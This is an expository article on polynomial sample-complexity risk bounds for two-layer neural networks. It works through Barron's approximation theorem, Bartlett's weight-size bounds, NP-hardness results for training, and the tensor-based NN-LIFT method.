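# Risk bounds with polynomial sample complexity for learning two-layer neural networks: what they assume and what they leave out

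## What a risk bound for a learned network says

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. A risk bound is a theorem that limits how far off the trained network will be, on average, on fresh examples of the same kind. Much of the theory concerns the two-layer network, which can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded region if it has enough neurons:

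f(x) = c + Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j), with j running from 1 to k.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the k terms in the sum is a neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset b_j, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. A common activation is the ReLU, max(0, z); older papers more often use sigmoidal activations, S-shaped curves that climb from 0 to 1. The output weights a_j then combine the neurons' outputs. Many papers call this a one-hidden-layer network. A network with 100 inputs and 10 neurons has k(d + 2) + 1 = 1,021 adjustable numbers.

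The training data are n pairs (x_i, y_i) of an input and its label, all independent draws from one unknown distribution. For any predictor h, the risk under squared loss is

R(h) = E[(Y − h(X))²],

the expected squared error on a fresh pair (X, Y) from that distribution. The training error is the same quantity averaged over the n pairs in hand. A learner can compute the training error but not the risk, and the two can differ widely, since a large enough network can fit every training label and still predict badly between the training points.

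Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model of learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the field that grew from it.

### A bound, clause by clause

Most of the results in this literature have roughly this form:

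*With n at least poly(d, k, 1/ε, log 1/δ) examples, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network whose risk is at most ε above the lowest possible.*

A theorem in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) closely fits the template. It assumes that inputs come from the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and that the mean label for each input is the output of a target network. This network has at most k ReLU neurons with no offsets, and its output weights are non-negative and sum to at most 1. For ε and δ below 1/10, Zheng's algorithm finds a network within squared error ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples and the number of arithmetic steps are each at most (1 + s²) · poly(d, k, 1/ε, log 1/δ), where s² is a known upper bound on the variance of the label noise.

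The number of examples in such a statement is the sample complexity. That many examples are enough, but fewer may also be enough, and only a separate lower bound could rule that out.

The bound allows a failure probability δ because the sample is random, and an unlucky one can be unrepresentative of the distribution however good the algorithm is. Repeating the algorithm makes δ small. If one run fails with probability 1/10, we can run the algorithm six times on separate data, test each resulting network on fresh examples, and keep the best. The probability that all six runs fail is one in a million. The extra data and computation grow only with log(1/δ), which is why Servedio drops δ from most of the results in the survey. Some theorems instead bound the risk averaged over all possible training samples. By Markov's inequality, an average of at most ε still implies a risk of at most ε/δ with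 probability at least 1 − δ, but this dependence on δ is much worse.

Papers define the accuracy ε differently. In Zheng's theorem, ε is the squared error. *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015), which introduced a tensor-based training method with a polynomial sample bound, uses ε² for the squared error. For a squared error of 0.01, a factor of 1/ε² in its sample count is therefore 100. A reader who took ε for the squared error would get 10,000.

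Finally, the template requires the bound to hold for every target in the class, since the learner does not know which one it faces. In Valiant's original model, the bound must also hold for every input distribution, but Zheng's theorem covers only one. Such a theorem is provable largely because it is restricted to a convenient distribution.

### Where the error comes from

Under squared loss the risk splits exactly in two. Write g(x) for the conditional mean of the label, the average of Y over all examples whose input is x. Then for every predictor h

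R(h) = E[(Y − g(X))²] + E[(g(X) − h(X))²].

This follows from writing Y − h(X) as (Y − g(X)) + (g(X) − h(X)) and expanding the square. The cross term is twice the expectation of (Y − g(X))(g(X) − h(X)). At any fixed input, the second factor is constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term is zero.

The first part of the risk is the variance of the label noise, and no predictor can have a risk below it. If the noise variance is 0.25, a perfect network has a risk of 0.25. The second part, called the excess risk, is the squared distance between the predictor and the conditional mean. The theorems bound this second part. Janzamin and colleagues use "risk" to mean the squared distance alone.

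Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, separate three causes of excess risk. The approximation error is the squared distance from g to the best network in the class, which would remain even with unlimited data. The estimation error (their "statistical error") comes from having n examples instead of the whole distribution. The optimisation error is the gap between the algorithm's training error and the lowest training error of any network in the class.

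A short chain of inequalities joins them. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between risk and training error.

- The risk of the trained network is at most its training error plus Δ.
- Its training error exceeds that of the best network in the class by at most the optimisation error.
- The training error of that best network is at most its risk plus Δ.

The excess risk is therefore at most the sum of the approximation error, the optimisation error and 2Δ. Δ has to be the largest difference over the whole class because the trained network depends on the data. If the network were fixed in advance, the law of large numbers would be enough.

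As *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes, enlarging the class of networks lowers the approximation error but raises the error due to finite data, so a class of intermediate size is best for a given number of samples n.

The optimisation term is the easiest to overlook. The training error is in general not a convex function of the weights, and Jiao and colleagues point out that an algorithm can settle at a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, even if the training error there is far above its minimum. Many analyses set the optimisation term to zero, which is a strong assumption about training. Andrew Barron's theorems of the early 1990s, for example, bound the risk of the best-fitting network but give no efficient way to find it.

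### Enough data, a fast algorithm, the right class

Learning a good network raises three separate questions: whether the class contains one, whether the data contain enough information to identify it, and whether any efficient algorithm can find it from the data.

On information alone the news is good. Take yes/no labels and a finite class of M candidate rules, one of which is correct, and measure error as the fraction of inputs that a rule gets wrong. A rule with error above ε agrees with n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). Adding this up over all M rules shows that

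n = (1/ε)(ln M + ln 1/δ)

examples suffice for any rule that fits them all to have error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Now apply this to the network with 1,021 adjustable numbers, with 32 bits for each number and a threshold on the output to give a yes or no. There are 2^32,672 such networks, so ln M is about 22,650, and for ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives roughly 2.3 million examples. That is a manageable data set. But the obvious way to find a network that fits it is to try them all, and the number of candidates has more than 9,800 digits.

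A polynomial sample bound does not guarantee a polynomial-time learning algorithm, and for some classes there is almost certainly no such algorithm. The same formula shows that polynomially many examples suffice to learn any Boolean circuit of polynomial size. But Servedio explains that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography rests), no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all of these circuits.

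The theorems fall into two settings, depending on whether the class contains the target. In the *realisable* setting, the conditional mean g is a network in the class, so the approximation error is zero even if the labels are noisy. In the *agnostic* setting, g can be any function, and the standard goal is a risk of at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the risk of the best network in the class.

Results for neural networks often reach something weaker. Zheng's agnostic theorem gives a risk of at most

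noise variance + C k³ log^(9/2)(2k/ε) · A + ε,

where A is the approximation error and C an unspecified constant. It is to the theorem's credit that the noise variance has coefficient 1, since a factor on the whole of OPT would multiply noise that no training can remove. The factor on A is another matter. Take k = 10 and set C and the logarithmic factor to 1. A target at squared distance 0.001 from the class then gets an allowance of 1. Networks in Zheng's class have a mean square of at most 1/2, so a target that close to one of them has a mean square below 0.55, and a predictor that always outputs 0 already does better than the bound. At this width the theorem has content only for targets that are very nearly networks of the required kind.

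A *proper* learner must return a member of the class it is learning, while an *improper* learner may return any predictor that is quick to evaluate. This difference can decide whether learning is feasible. Servedio's example concerns rules on d yes/no attributes of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", with three groups of any length. Finding such a rule that fits given examples is as hard as colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no two neighbours match, which is an NP-complete problem. But each such rule is equivalent to an "and" of clauses like "A or C or E", and there are at most about (2d)³ such clauses. A learner can start with all of them and remove every clause that is false on some positive example. This takes polynomial time and predicts well, though the result need not have the three-group form.

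Zheng's learner is mildly improper. Its output is still a positive ReLU network, but it can have up to k + min(k, d) neurons in the realisable case and on the order of k log(2/ε) in the agnostic case.

### What "polynomial" means

A quantity is polynomial in the dimension d if it grows no faster than some fixed power of d. Doubling d multiplies such a bound by a constant, while an exponential bound is multiplied by a constant each time d increases by one. At d = 100, d³ is a million and 2^d is about 10^30. This is why theorists treat "polynomial" as the dividing line between feasible and infeasible.

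A polynomial bound can still be impractical. For example, d^10 is polynomial, but at d = 100 it is 10^20, more examples than anyone will collect. Zheng proves that the exponents do not depend on the problem but does not give their values, so the theorem establishes polynomial growth but not whether the algorithm is usable at any particular size.

Constants raise a similar difficulty. Voigtlaender (2022), in *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, studies functions whose Fourier transform has little weight at high frequencies. Two-layer networks approximate these functions well, and the average error falls with the number of samples at a rate that hardly depends on d. But Voigtlaender notes that the constant factors may depend on d in a way the paper does not examine, and that the error might only start to fall at this rate after a number of samples that grows quickly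 with d.

A polynomial sample bound can still be exponential in d if it depends on other quantities that grow exponentially with d. The bound of Janzamin and colleagues is polynomial in d and k, but also in the conditioning of the weights (how far the neurons' weight vectors are from linear dependence) and in 1/ψ, where ψ is the lowest value of the input density on the region the method uses. For standard normal inputs, a typical point lies about √d from the origin, where the density is (2πe)^(−d/2), and close to half of all inputs lie farther out, where the density is even lower. With ψ at that level, 1/ψ is about 4.1^d, or 2 × 10^12 at d = 20. Zheng's theorem is interesting in large part because it has no conditioning term.

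### What an average leaves out

Risk is an average over inputs, so very different predictors can have the same risk. With no label noise, a network that is off by 0.1 on every input has a squared risk of 0.01, and so does a network that is exactly right on 99% of inputs and off by 1 on the rest. The risk does limit how common large errors are. The fraction of inputs with an error of t or more is at most the risk divided by t², so in this example at most 4% of inputs can be off by 0.5 or more, but the risk alone doesn't identify which ones.

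A trained network can be accurate on average and still make large errors at some inputs. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. The network's average absolute error was 0.0028, and its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large. They also prove that accuracy at every input can require a number of examples exponential in the input dimension d. A ReLU network can represent a spike so narrow that it misses every sample point, and no learner can then tell it from the zero function. Their construction needs at least two hidden layers, so it does not cover two-layer networks, which have only one.

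Voigtlaender's result comes closer to that class. For the functions with few high frequencies, the root-mean-square error falls as n^(−1/2 − 1/d) and the largest error as n^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors, even when the learner can choose the sample points. At d = 100, halving the root-mean-square error takes about four times as many samples, while halving the largest error takes 2^100 times as many.

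The bound is also limited because it averages over the training distribution. Servedio defends this as a natural condition on learning, since an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah may find the knowledge useless in a rainforest. A weaker bound still holds under a new distribution if the target stays the same and no region of inputs is more than M times as likely as it was under the old one. The squared distance to the target then grows by at most a factor of M. In the example above, new data drawn entirely from the bad 1% would have M = 100, and the risk would go from 0.01 to 1. If the new inputs fall where the training distribution had no weight, there is no finite M and the bound gives no limit on the error.

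## 1989 to 1998: bounds for the best-fitting network, without an efficient way to find it

Two papers from 1989 proved that two-layer networks are universal approximators. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) showed that networks with any continuous sigmoidal activation can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube [0, 1]^d to within any tolerance at every point. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved the same for any nondecreasing activation that rises from 0 to 1, even a discontinuous one.

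Cybenko's proof assumes, for contradiction, that the networks fail to approximate some continuous function. Functional analysis then gives a nonzero signed measure, a spread of positive and negative mass over the cube, under which every neuron integrates to zero. As a neuron gets steeper, it approaches a step with value 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so the positive and negative mass on each side of every plane must cancel out. Only the zero measure has this property, which contradicts the measure being nonzero.

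The argument doesn't construct a network, so it doesn't give the number of neurons needed. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the resources many methods need grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Universal approximation doesn't give the number of examples needed either. Hornik and colleagues also proved that n neurons can match any n labels at n distinct inputs exactly, for activations that reach 0 and 1. When a network can have as many neurons as there are training examples, a perfect fit is therefore always possible and is no evidence of accuracy on new inputs. A useful bound must specify how fast the error falls as neurons are added, and for which target functions.

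### Barron's approximation theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, gave such a rate. The theorem measures a target by its Fourier transform, which writes the function as a superposition of waves:

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω.

Here ω is a vector of d frequencies, and |f̂(ω)| is the strength of the wave at that frequency. The Barron constant is the total strength of the waves, with each one weighted by the length of its frequency vector:

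C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

It is small for functions that vary slowly and large for functions with strong high-frequency waves. The theorem covers every target with finite C_f, every sigmoidal activation, every number of neurons k, and every distribution of inputs on a ball of radius r around the origin. For each such combination there is a two-layer network f_k with

E[(f(X) − f_k(X))²] ≤ (2rC_f)²/k.

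A note that Barron added in proof improves the right-hand side to (rC_f)²/k. With r = C_f = 1, a hundred neurons are enough for a squared error of 0.01, whatever the dimension.

The proof turns the target into an average. Since f is real, we can write θ(ω) for the phase of each wave and get

f(x) − f(0) = ∫ [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)] |f̂(ω)| dω.

Now multiply and divide the integrand by |ω|/C_f. The function p(ω) = |ω| |f̂(ω)|/C_f is never negative and integrates to 1, so it is a probability density over frequencies. The equation becomes

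f(x) − f(0) = E[g(x, ω)], where g(x, ω) = (C_f/|ω|) [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)]

and ω is a random frequency with density p. A cosine never changes by more than its argument does, so |g(x, ω)| is at most C_f |ω·x|/|ω|, which is at most rC_f on the ball.

Suppose we draw k frequencies independently from p and average the k resulting waves. At each x the average has the right mean, and its variance is at most (rC_f)²/k, because averaging k independent draws divides the variance by k. The expected squared error over random inputs therefore has the same bound. At least one draw of k frequencies must have an error no larger than the expected error, so some set of k waves meets this bound. Barron credits this sampling argument to Bernard Maurey.

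We still have to replace the waves with sigmoidal neurons. Each wave g varies only along the direction of its own ω, with slope at most C_f. Over the width 2r of the ball, a staircase whose steps have a total height of at most 2rC_f can therefore approximate it as closely as we like. So f − f(0) is also an average of single steps, up or down, of height at most 2rC_f, and a steep sigmoid is nearly a step. Drawing k steps instead of k waves gives the bound (2rC_f)²/k. The improvement in the note comes from subtracting 1/2 from the sigmoid, which moves its range from [0, 1] to [−1/2, 1/2] and halves the largest value a term can take. Adjusting the network's constant c compensates for the shift.

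The neurons' directions have to depend on the target. Barron also proved that if we fix k functions in advance and adjust only their coefficients, as with polynomials or splines, every combination has squared error of at least order (C_f/d)² k^(−2/d) for some target with the given C_f. At d = 100, halving this lower bound takes 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many functions, while halving Barron's upper bound for networks takes twice as many neurons. This is because in high dimensions there are exponentially many mutually orthogonal waves with similar frequencies, and k fixed functions cannot approximate all of them well.

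The proof makes neurons arbitrarily steep, which is awkward for statistics, since one cannot cover an unbounded set of weights with finitely many candidates. Barron therefore proved a second version that limits the steepness. On the unit ball, let each neuron have the form σ(τ(a·x + b)) with |a| and |b| at most 1. The root-mean-square error is then at most

2C_f (1/√k + δ_τ),

where δ_τ measures how far a sigmoid of steepness τ is from a true step. It is the smallest value, over widths η between 0 and 1/2, of

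2η + the largest gap between σ(τz) and the step at any |z| ≥ η.

Within η of a jump, the sigmoid can be badly wrong, but the staircase has many small steps, so this adds only 2η to the error. Farther away, the error comes only from the sigmoid's tail, which is at most e^(−τη) for the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Choosing η = (ln τ)/τ then gives δ_τ ≤ (1 + 2 ln τ)/τ. With k = 100 and τ = 46, δ_τ is at most 0.19, compared with 0.1 for 1/√k. The whole error stays at order 1/√k if τ grows only like √k ln k.

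### From approximation to risk

A learner has examples of the target but not its Fourier transform, so *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) also accounts for the error in estimating the weights from n examples. The inputs now lie in the cube [−1, 1]^d, and C_f uses the sum of the absolute frequencies |ω_1| + … + |ω_d| in place of the length |ω|. The labels lie in a known interval, and their conditional mean is the target f, which need not be a network. The sigmoid must have bounded slope and approach its limits reasonably fast.

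The estimator is the network with the smallest training error on a finite grid of weights, with its outputs clipped to the range of the labels. Let M be the number of networks on the grid. An earlier theorem of Barron's limits the expected excess risk to a constant times

(approximation error of the grid) + (constant) × (ln M)/n.

The second term has the same form as the count for a finite class of rules, where n had to grow with ln M. A network has k(d + 2) + 1 weights, and ln M is that number times roughly the logarithm of the number of grid values per weight. The bounded-weight version of the approximation theorem is what makes the grid finite, and a grid fine enough to preserve the error of order C_f²/k needs only polynomially many values per weight. The excess risk is therefore of order

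C_f²/k + (kd/n) log n.

More neurons reduce the first term and increase the second. The two are equal when

k = C_f √(n/(d log n)),

and the bound is then of order C_f √((d/n) log n). For a risk of ε (a squared error here), n must grow like C_f² d/ε², up to logarithms. This is polynomial in the dimension as long as C_f is. If C_f is unknown, Barron shows that adding a penalty for complexity to the training error lets the data choose k at no cost in the order of the bound.

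When C_f = 1, d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the best width without the logarithm is k = 100, which makes each term 0.01. Including the natural logarithm of n, which is 13.8, lowers the best width to 27 and raises each term to about 0.037.

The constants also matter with a million examples. For labels between 0 and 1, one choice that Barron's theorem allows multiplies the whole bound by 2.5 and the estimation term by a further 3. If we take the approximation error as exactly C_f²/k and the logarithmic factor as ln n, the best width is about 16 and the bound is 0.32. Always predicting 1/2 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is uninformative. With 100 million examples, the same calculation gives about 0.04.

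The rate is the more impressive part of Barron's bound, because halving the bound takes only about four times as many examples. If we know only that a function has s bounded derivatives, the best possible risk falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With s = 2 and d = 100, halving that risk takes 2^26, or about 67 million, times as many examples.

### Whether this escapes the curse of dimensionality

The exponent of n in Barron's bound does not depend on d, but C_f may. Barron says so plainly in both papers.

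For some families of targets, the growth is slow. The Fourier transform of the Gaussian kernel f(x) = e^(−|x|²/2) is the standard normal density, so C_f in the 1993 sense is the average length of a standard normal vector, which is at most √d, or 10 at d = 100. The 1994 version uses the sum of the coordinates' absolute values instead, which averages √(2/π) · d, or about 80. The number of examples needed to bring each term of the risk bound to 0.01, ignoring logarithms, then rises from a million to 6.4 billion. That number is large, but it grows only as d³.

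The Gaussian is also an easy test. For inputs spread evenly over the cube, it is so close to zero at most points that always predicting 0 gives a squared error of about 2 × 10^(−13) at d = 100. Ridge functions, which vary along only one direction, are a better case for Barron's class because their C_f in the 1993 sense does not depend on d. Barron also bounds C_f for sums, and for products of functions whose total wave strength is moderate.

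Other targets are far worse. According to Barron, C_f is exponentially large for many radial functions (those that depend only on the distance from the origin) and for many products of one-variable functions. A target on bits makes the growth easy to calculate. Group d bits into d/2 pairs, and let f be −1 if the number of pairs with both bits equal to 1 is odd, and +1 otherwise. This f is a product with one factor for each pair (x, y), namely

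½ [1 + (−1)^x + (−1)^y − (−1)^(x+y)].

The absolute values of the four coefficients sum to 2, so the absolute values of the whole product's coefficients sum to 2^(d/2). Weighting these values by frequency before summing gives C_f = π(d/2) 2^(d/2), which is about 1.8 × 10^17 at d = 100.

No way of extending the target beyond the corners of the cube brings C_f below about 2^(d/4)/d. This matters because the corners are the only inputs, so Barron's theorem lets us choose whichever extension makes C_f smallest. The proof of the theorem writes f − f(0) as an average of threshold neurons with heights of at most 2C_f. The average product of this f with any threshold neuron, over all the corners, is at most ½ d · 2^(−d/4), so every neuron is nearly unrelated to the target and the heights have to be very large. At d = 100, C_f is at least 300,000, and Barron's bound needs about 10 trillion neurons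 to guarantee a squared error of 0.01. A network with one more hidden layer computes the same function exactly with about d threshold neurons, half of them to detect the pairs and half to tell odd from even.

Smoothness does not rule out such cases. Barron shows that C_f is finite on bounded regions if the target has continuous derivatives up to order ⌊d/2⌋ + 2, which is order 52 for 100 variables, but even then C_f can be exponentially large. With about d/2 derivatives, classical methods achieve the same rate per adjustable coefficient, though they need exponentially many coefficients to begin with. So part of the apparent escape from the curse of dimensionality comes from a class of targets that becomes more restrictive as d grows. Barron's theorem moves the difficulty from the rate into C_f, so it is an improvement only for targets with a small C_f.

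### Weight size instead of neuron count

Barron's estimation term grows with the number of weights, in line with the usual view at the time. Baum and Haussler (1988), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, had derived sample sizes for threshold networks from the number of neurons and weights. Bartlett (1993), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*, proved that the number of examples two-layer threshold networks need in the worst case grows at least linearly with the number of weights. In practice, however, networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights.

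Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, offered an explanation. The result concerns classification with labels −1 and +1, where the sign of the network's output is the prediction. The size of the output also matters, since a network that outputs 0.9 is further from changing its mind than one that outputs 0.01. The conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important…* (1996), has the following theorem. Fix a margin γ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class has an error rate on fresh examples below

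(fraction of training examples with the wrong sign or an output smaller than γ in size) + √((2/n) [D ln(50en/D) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ)]).

D is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. This is the largest number of inputs for which we can set a reference level for each input so that, for every combination of "above" and "below", some network in the class has outputs that differ from the levels in those directions by at least γ/16. D can be finite even for a class with unlimited neurons because smaller variations in the output don't count.

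For two-layer networks with a bounded, Lipschitz activation (one with limited slope) and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most A, Bartlett shows that D is of order A²d/γ², up to logarithms, regardless of the number of neurons. If each hidden neuron's weights also sum to at most A and the inputs are bounded, D is of order A⁶ (log d)/γ⁴, and the excess error is of order A³ √((log d)/n). This second bound on D grows only logarithmically with the dimension d but much faster with A, so it is smaller than the first only when d is large enough. With γ = 1 and constants ignored, d must exceed about 70 if A = 2 and about 100,000 if A = 10.

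The bound does not depend on width because of the same sampling argument that Barron used. If the absolute values of a network's output weights sum to A, its output is A times a weighted average of its neurons, some with their signs flipped. If the activation stays between −1 and 1, replacing this average with that of m neurons drawn at random according to their weights gives an expected squared error of at most A²/m. For a network with a million neurons and A = 10, some selection of 400 neurons, with repeats allowed, therefore reproduces the output to within a root-mean-square error of 0.5 on any given data set. To within that error, the wide network is no more complicated than one with 400 neurons. Barron's networks have small output weights in this sense, since the absolute values sum to at most 2rC_f.

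With D = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, the square root in Bartlett's bound is about 2.4. Since an error rate is never above 1, the bound is uninformative at this sample size. Reducing the square root to 0.1 takes about 1.4 billion examples. The theorem is better evidence about which quantity matters than about how many examples to collect. Bartlett took it as support for weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and for early stopping, which ends training before the weights have grown large. Later work extended the idea to other losses and other measures of weight size.

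### The cost of finding the best fit

Barron's risk bound applies to the network with the smallest training error, with or without a complexity penalty. Bartlett's bound applies to any network in the class, but is useful only for one with small weights that fits the training data with a good margin. Neither theorem gives a fast method for finding such a network, and Barron's grid is far too large to search exhaustively. Barron wrote in 1993 that no known algorithm provably produced accurate estimates for this class in time polynomial in the number of variables.

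Barron made the search smaller by using a lemma of Lee Jones, which shows that we can build the network one neuron at a time. At step k we shrink the existing network by some factor and add one neuron, choosing the factor and the neuron to minimize the error. The squared error still falls as 1/k, even if each step misses the best choice by an amount of order 1/k². Each search then involves about d weights instead of kd. But the error still has many local minima as a function of the new neuron's weights, and Barron left open how to search among them.

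Blum and Rivest (1988) had already given evidence that fitting even tiny networks could be intractable. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, they considered a network with d binary inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, all three of them threshold units. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit every example in a given labelled list is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, including thousands for which none is known.

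The proof encodes a known NP-complete problem, set splitting, as a data set. We have a set of items and a list of its subsets, and want to divide the items into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely within one group. Blum and Rivest give each item its own input coordinate and create these examples:

- The origin, with a positive label.
- For each item, the point with a single 1 in that item's coordinate, with a negative label.
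- For each listed subset, the point with 1s in the coordinates of all its items, with a positive label.

Each of the two hidden neurons defines a plane. If the two planes together cut off every negative point from the origin and leave all the positive points on the origin's side of both, then grouping the items by which plane cuts them off solves the puzzle. A plane that cut off every item in a listed subset would also cut off the sum of their points, because each point lies beyond the plane and adding them only goes farther in that direction. But that sum is the subset's own point, which is positive, so no listed subset falls entirely in one group. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives two suitable planes. With items 1, 2, 3 and subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one plane cuts off items 1 and 3 and the other cuts off item 2. Six extra points in three further dimensions prevent the output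 neuron from combining the planes in any other way.

This result applies to threshold neurons and a perfect fit, neither of which Barron's bound requires. Later hardness results relaxed both conditions. DasGupta and colleagues (1995) proved hardness for a three-neuron network with a particular continuous activation, and noted that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the input dimension is fixed. Hush (1999), in *Training a Sigmoidal Node Is Hard*, showed that finding near-optimal weights for one sigmoidal neuron is NP-hard when the error is the sum of absolute differences. This matters for building a network one neuron at a time, because each step has to fit one neuron.

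Šíma (2002), in *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard*, proved the corresponding result for squared error. For an activation with values between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to find weights whose average squared training error is within 5/(12d) of the lowest possible. This tolerance shrinks as the dimension d grows, and is about 0.004 at d = 100. The theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient algorithm that comes within 0.01 of the best fit at that dimension, which would add little to the risk in the example above. DasGupta and Hammer, in *On approximate learning by multi-layered feedforward circuits*, proved a hardness result for classification. With two hidden sigmoidal neurons and a condition that keeps the outputs away from the decision boundary, it is NP-hard to get within some constant factor of the largest possible share of correctly classified examples.

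ReLU networks are no easier in the worst case. Manurangsi and a co-author proved in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) that approximately minimising the squared training error of a single ReLU is NP-hard, and that with two ReLUs minimising it is NP-hard even when some choice of weights fits the data perfectly (the realisable case). Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that deciding whether any weights bring a general network's error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is probably harder than anything in NP.

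All of these proofs use data sets built to be difficult, and most require the answer to be a network of a prescribed form. Relaxing the form can help a great deal, as in Servedio's example. Blum and Rivest give another example, in which the output neuron computes whether exactly one of the two hidden neurons is on. Fitting this network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single threshold neuron can classify the same data if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, about 5,000 numbers for d = 100, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. Limiting the size of the problem also helps. Manurangsi and a co-author give an algorithm for k ReLUs when the weights and inputs lie in the unit ball. Its running time is polynomial in d but exponential in a power of k/ε, so it is efficient for a few neurons and a coarse accuracy but far too slow for the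 hundred neurons and squared error of 0.01 in Barron's example.

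## 2015: a training method with a polynomial sample bound

In the hardness proofs, an adversary chooses the data set. Learning may be easier when the input distribution is known, and the 2015 method of Janzamin and colleagues assumes that the learner has a formula for the density p(x) of the inputs. The learner can then recover the first-layer weights from certain averages of the labels, without searching for the lowest training error. Janzamin and colleagues call the method NN-LIFT, for "Neural Network LearnIng using Feature Tensors", and present it as the first efficient training method for neural networks with a guaranteed risk bound.

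In the basic, realisable setting, each label is 0 or 1, and its mean at input x is the output f(x) of a two-layer network with k neurons. Here k is at most d, and each weight vector w_j has length 1. The paper's Theorem 5 deals with targets that are not networks. NN-LIFT finds the weight vectors first, then the biases b_j, and finally the output weights a_j and the constant c. With d = 100 and k = 10, the first step finds 1,000 of the 1,021 unknown numbers.

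### Score functions

The first step needs derivatives of f, but the learner only has noisy values of f at random points. Integration by parts gets round this. In one dimension,

E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = E[f(x) · (−p′(x)/p(x))],

provided that f(x)p(x) vanishes at both ends of the range. The last expression contains no derivative of f. Since the label y has mean f(x), we can also put y in place of f(x), so the average of −y p′(x)/p(x) over the examples estimates the average slope of f. For a standard normal input, −p′(x)/p(x) is just x, and the formula is an identity that Charles Stein published in 1972.

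Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2014), in *Score Function Features for Discriminative Learning*, extended Stein's identity to higher derivatives. They defined the score function of order m as

S_m(x) = (−1)^m ∇^m p(x) / p(x),

where ∇^m p is the array of all m-th partial derivatives of p. S₁ is a vector, S₂ is a matrix, and S₃ is a third-order tensor, a d × d × d array of numbers. Integrating by parts m times gives

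E[y S_m(x)] = E[∇^m f(x)].

For Gaussian inputs, the score functions are the Hermite polynomials. The (a, b, c) entry of S₃(x) is x_a x_b x_c when all three indices differ, x_a(x_b² − 1) when b = c ≠ a, and x_a³ − 3x_a when a = b = c.

The identity fails if the density does not fall to zero at the edge of its region. *Training Input-Output Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Methods* (2016) applies the same idea to networks with memory and gives the exact condition. Every product of p, a derivative of f and a score function must go to zero at the boundary when the orders of the derivative and the score function add up to m − 1. Inputs spread evenly over a cube violate this condition. Their density is constant, so S₃ is zero at every example, and the average of y S₃(x) is zero whatever f is. Inputs made of bits have no density. Janzamin and colleagues consider it reasonable to exclude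 them, because learning networks on bits includes the problem of learning parities from noisy labels, which is thought to be hard.

### From averages to weight vectors

Write z_j = w_j · x + b_j for the input to neuron j. Each time we differentiate a_j σ(z_j) with respect to a coordinate of x, the chain rule produces one more factor from w_j. Three derivatives therefore give a_j σ‴(z_j) times a product of three entries of w_j, and averaging over x gives

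E[y S₃(x)] = Σ_j λ_j w_j ⊗ w_j ⊗ w_j, with λ_j = a_j E[σ‴(z_j)].

Here w ⊗ w ⊗ w is the array whose (a, b, c) entry is w_a w_b w_c. The activation, bias and output weight of neuron j matter only through the number λ_j. NN-LIFT estimates the left side by averaging y S₃(x) over the n examples, then searches for the vectors w_j on the right.

Lower orders do not contain enough information. The first-order average is a single vector, a weighted sum of all the w_j. The second-order average is a matrix,

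M₂ = E[y S₂(x)] = Σ_j λ̃_j w_j w_jᵀ, with λ̃_j = a_j E[σ″(z_j)],

and many different sets of vectors can produce the same matrix. In two dimensions, for example, any two perpendicular unit vectors with λ̃_1 = λ̃_2 = 1 give the identity matrix. This is because u₁² + u₂² looks the same after any rotation of the axes. The cubic u₁³ + u₂³ does not, and its form shows where the axes are. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, review the conditions under which a third-order tensor has only one decomposition of this kind. Linearly independent w_j are enough.

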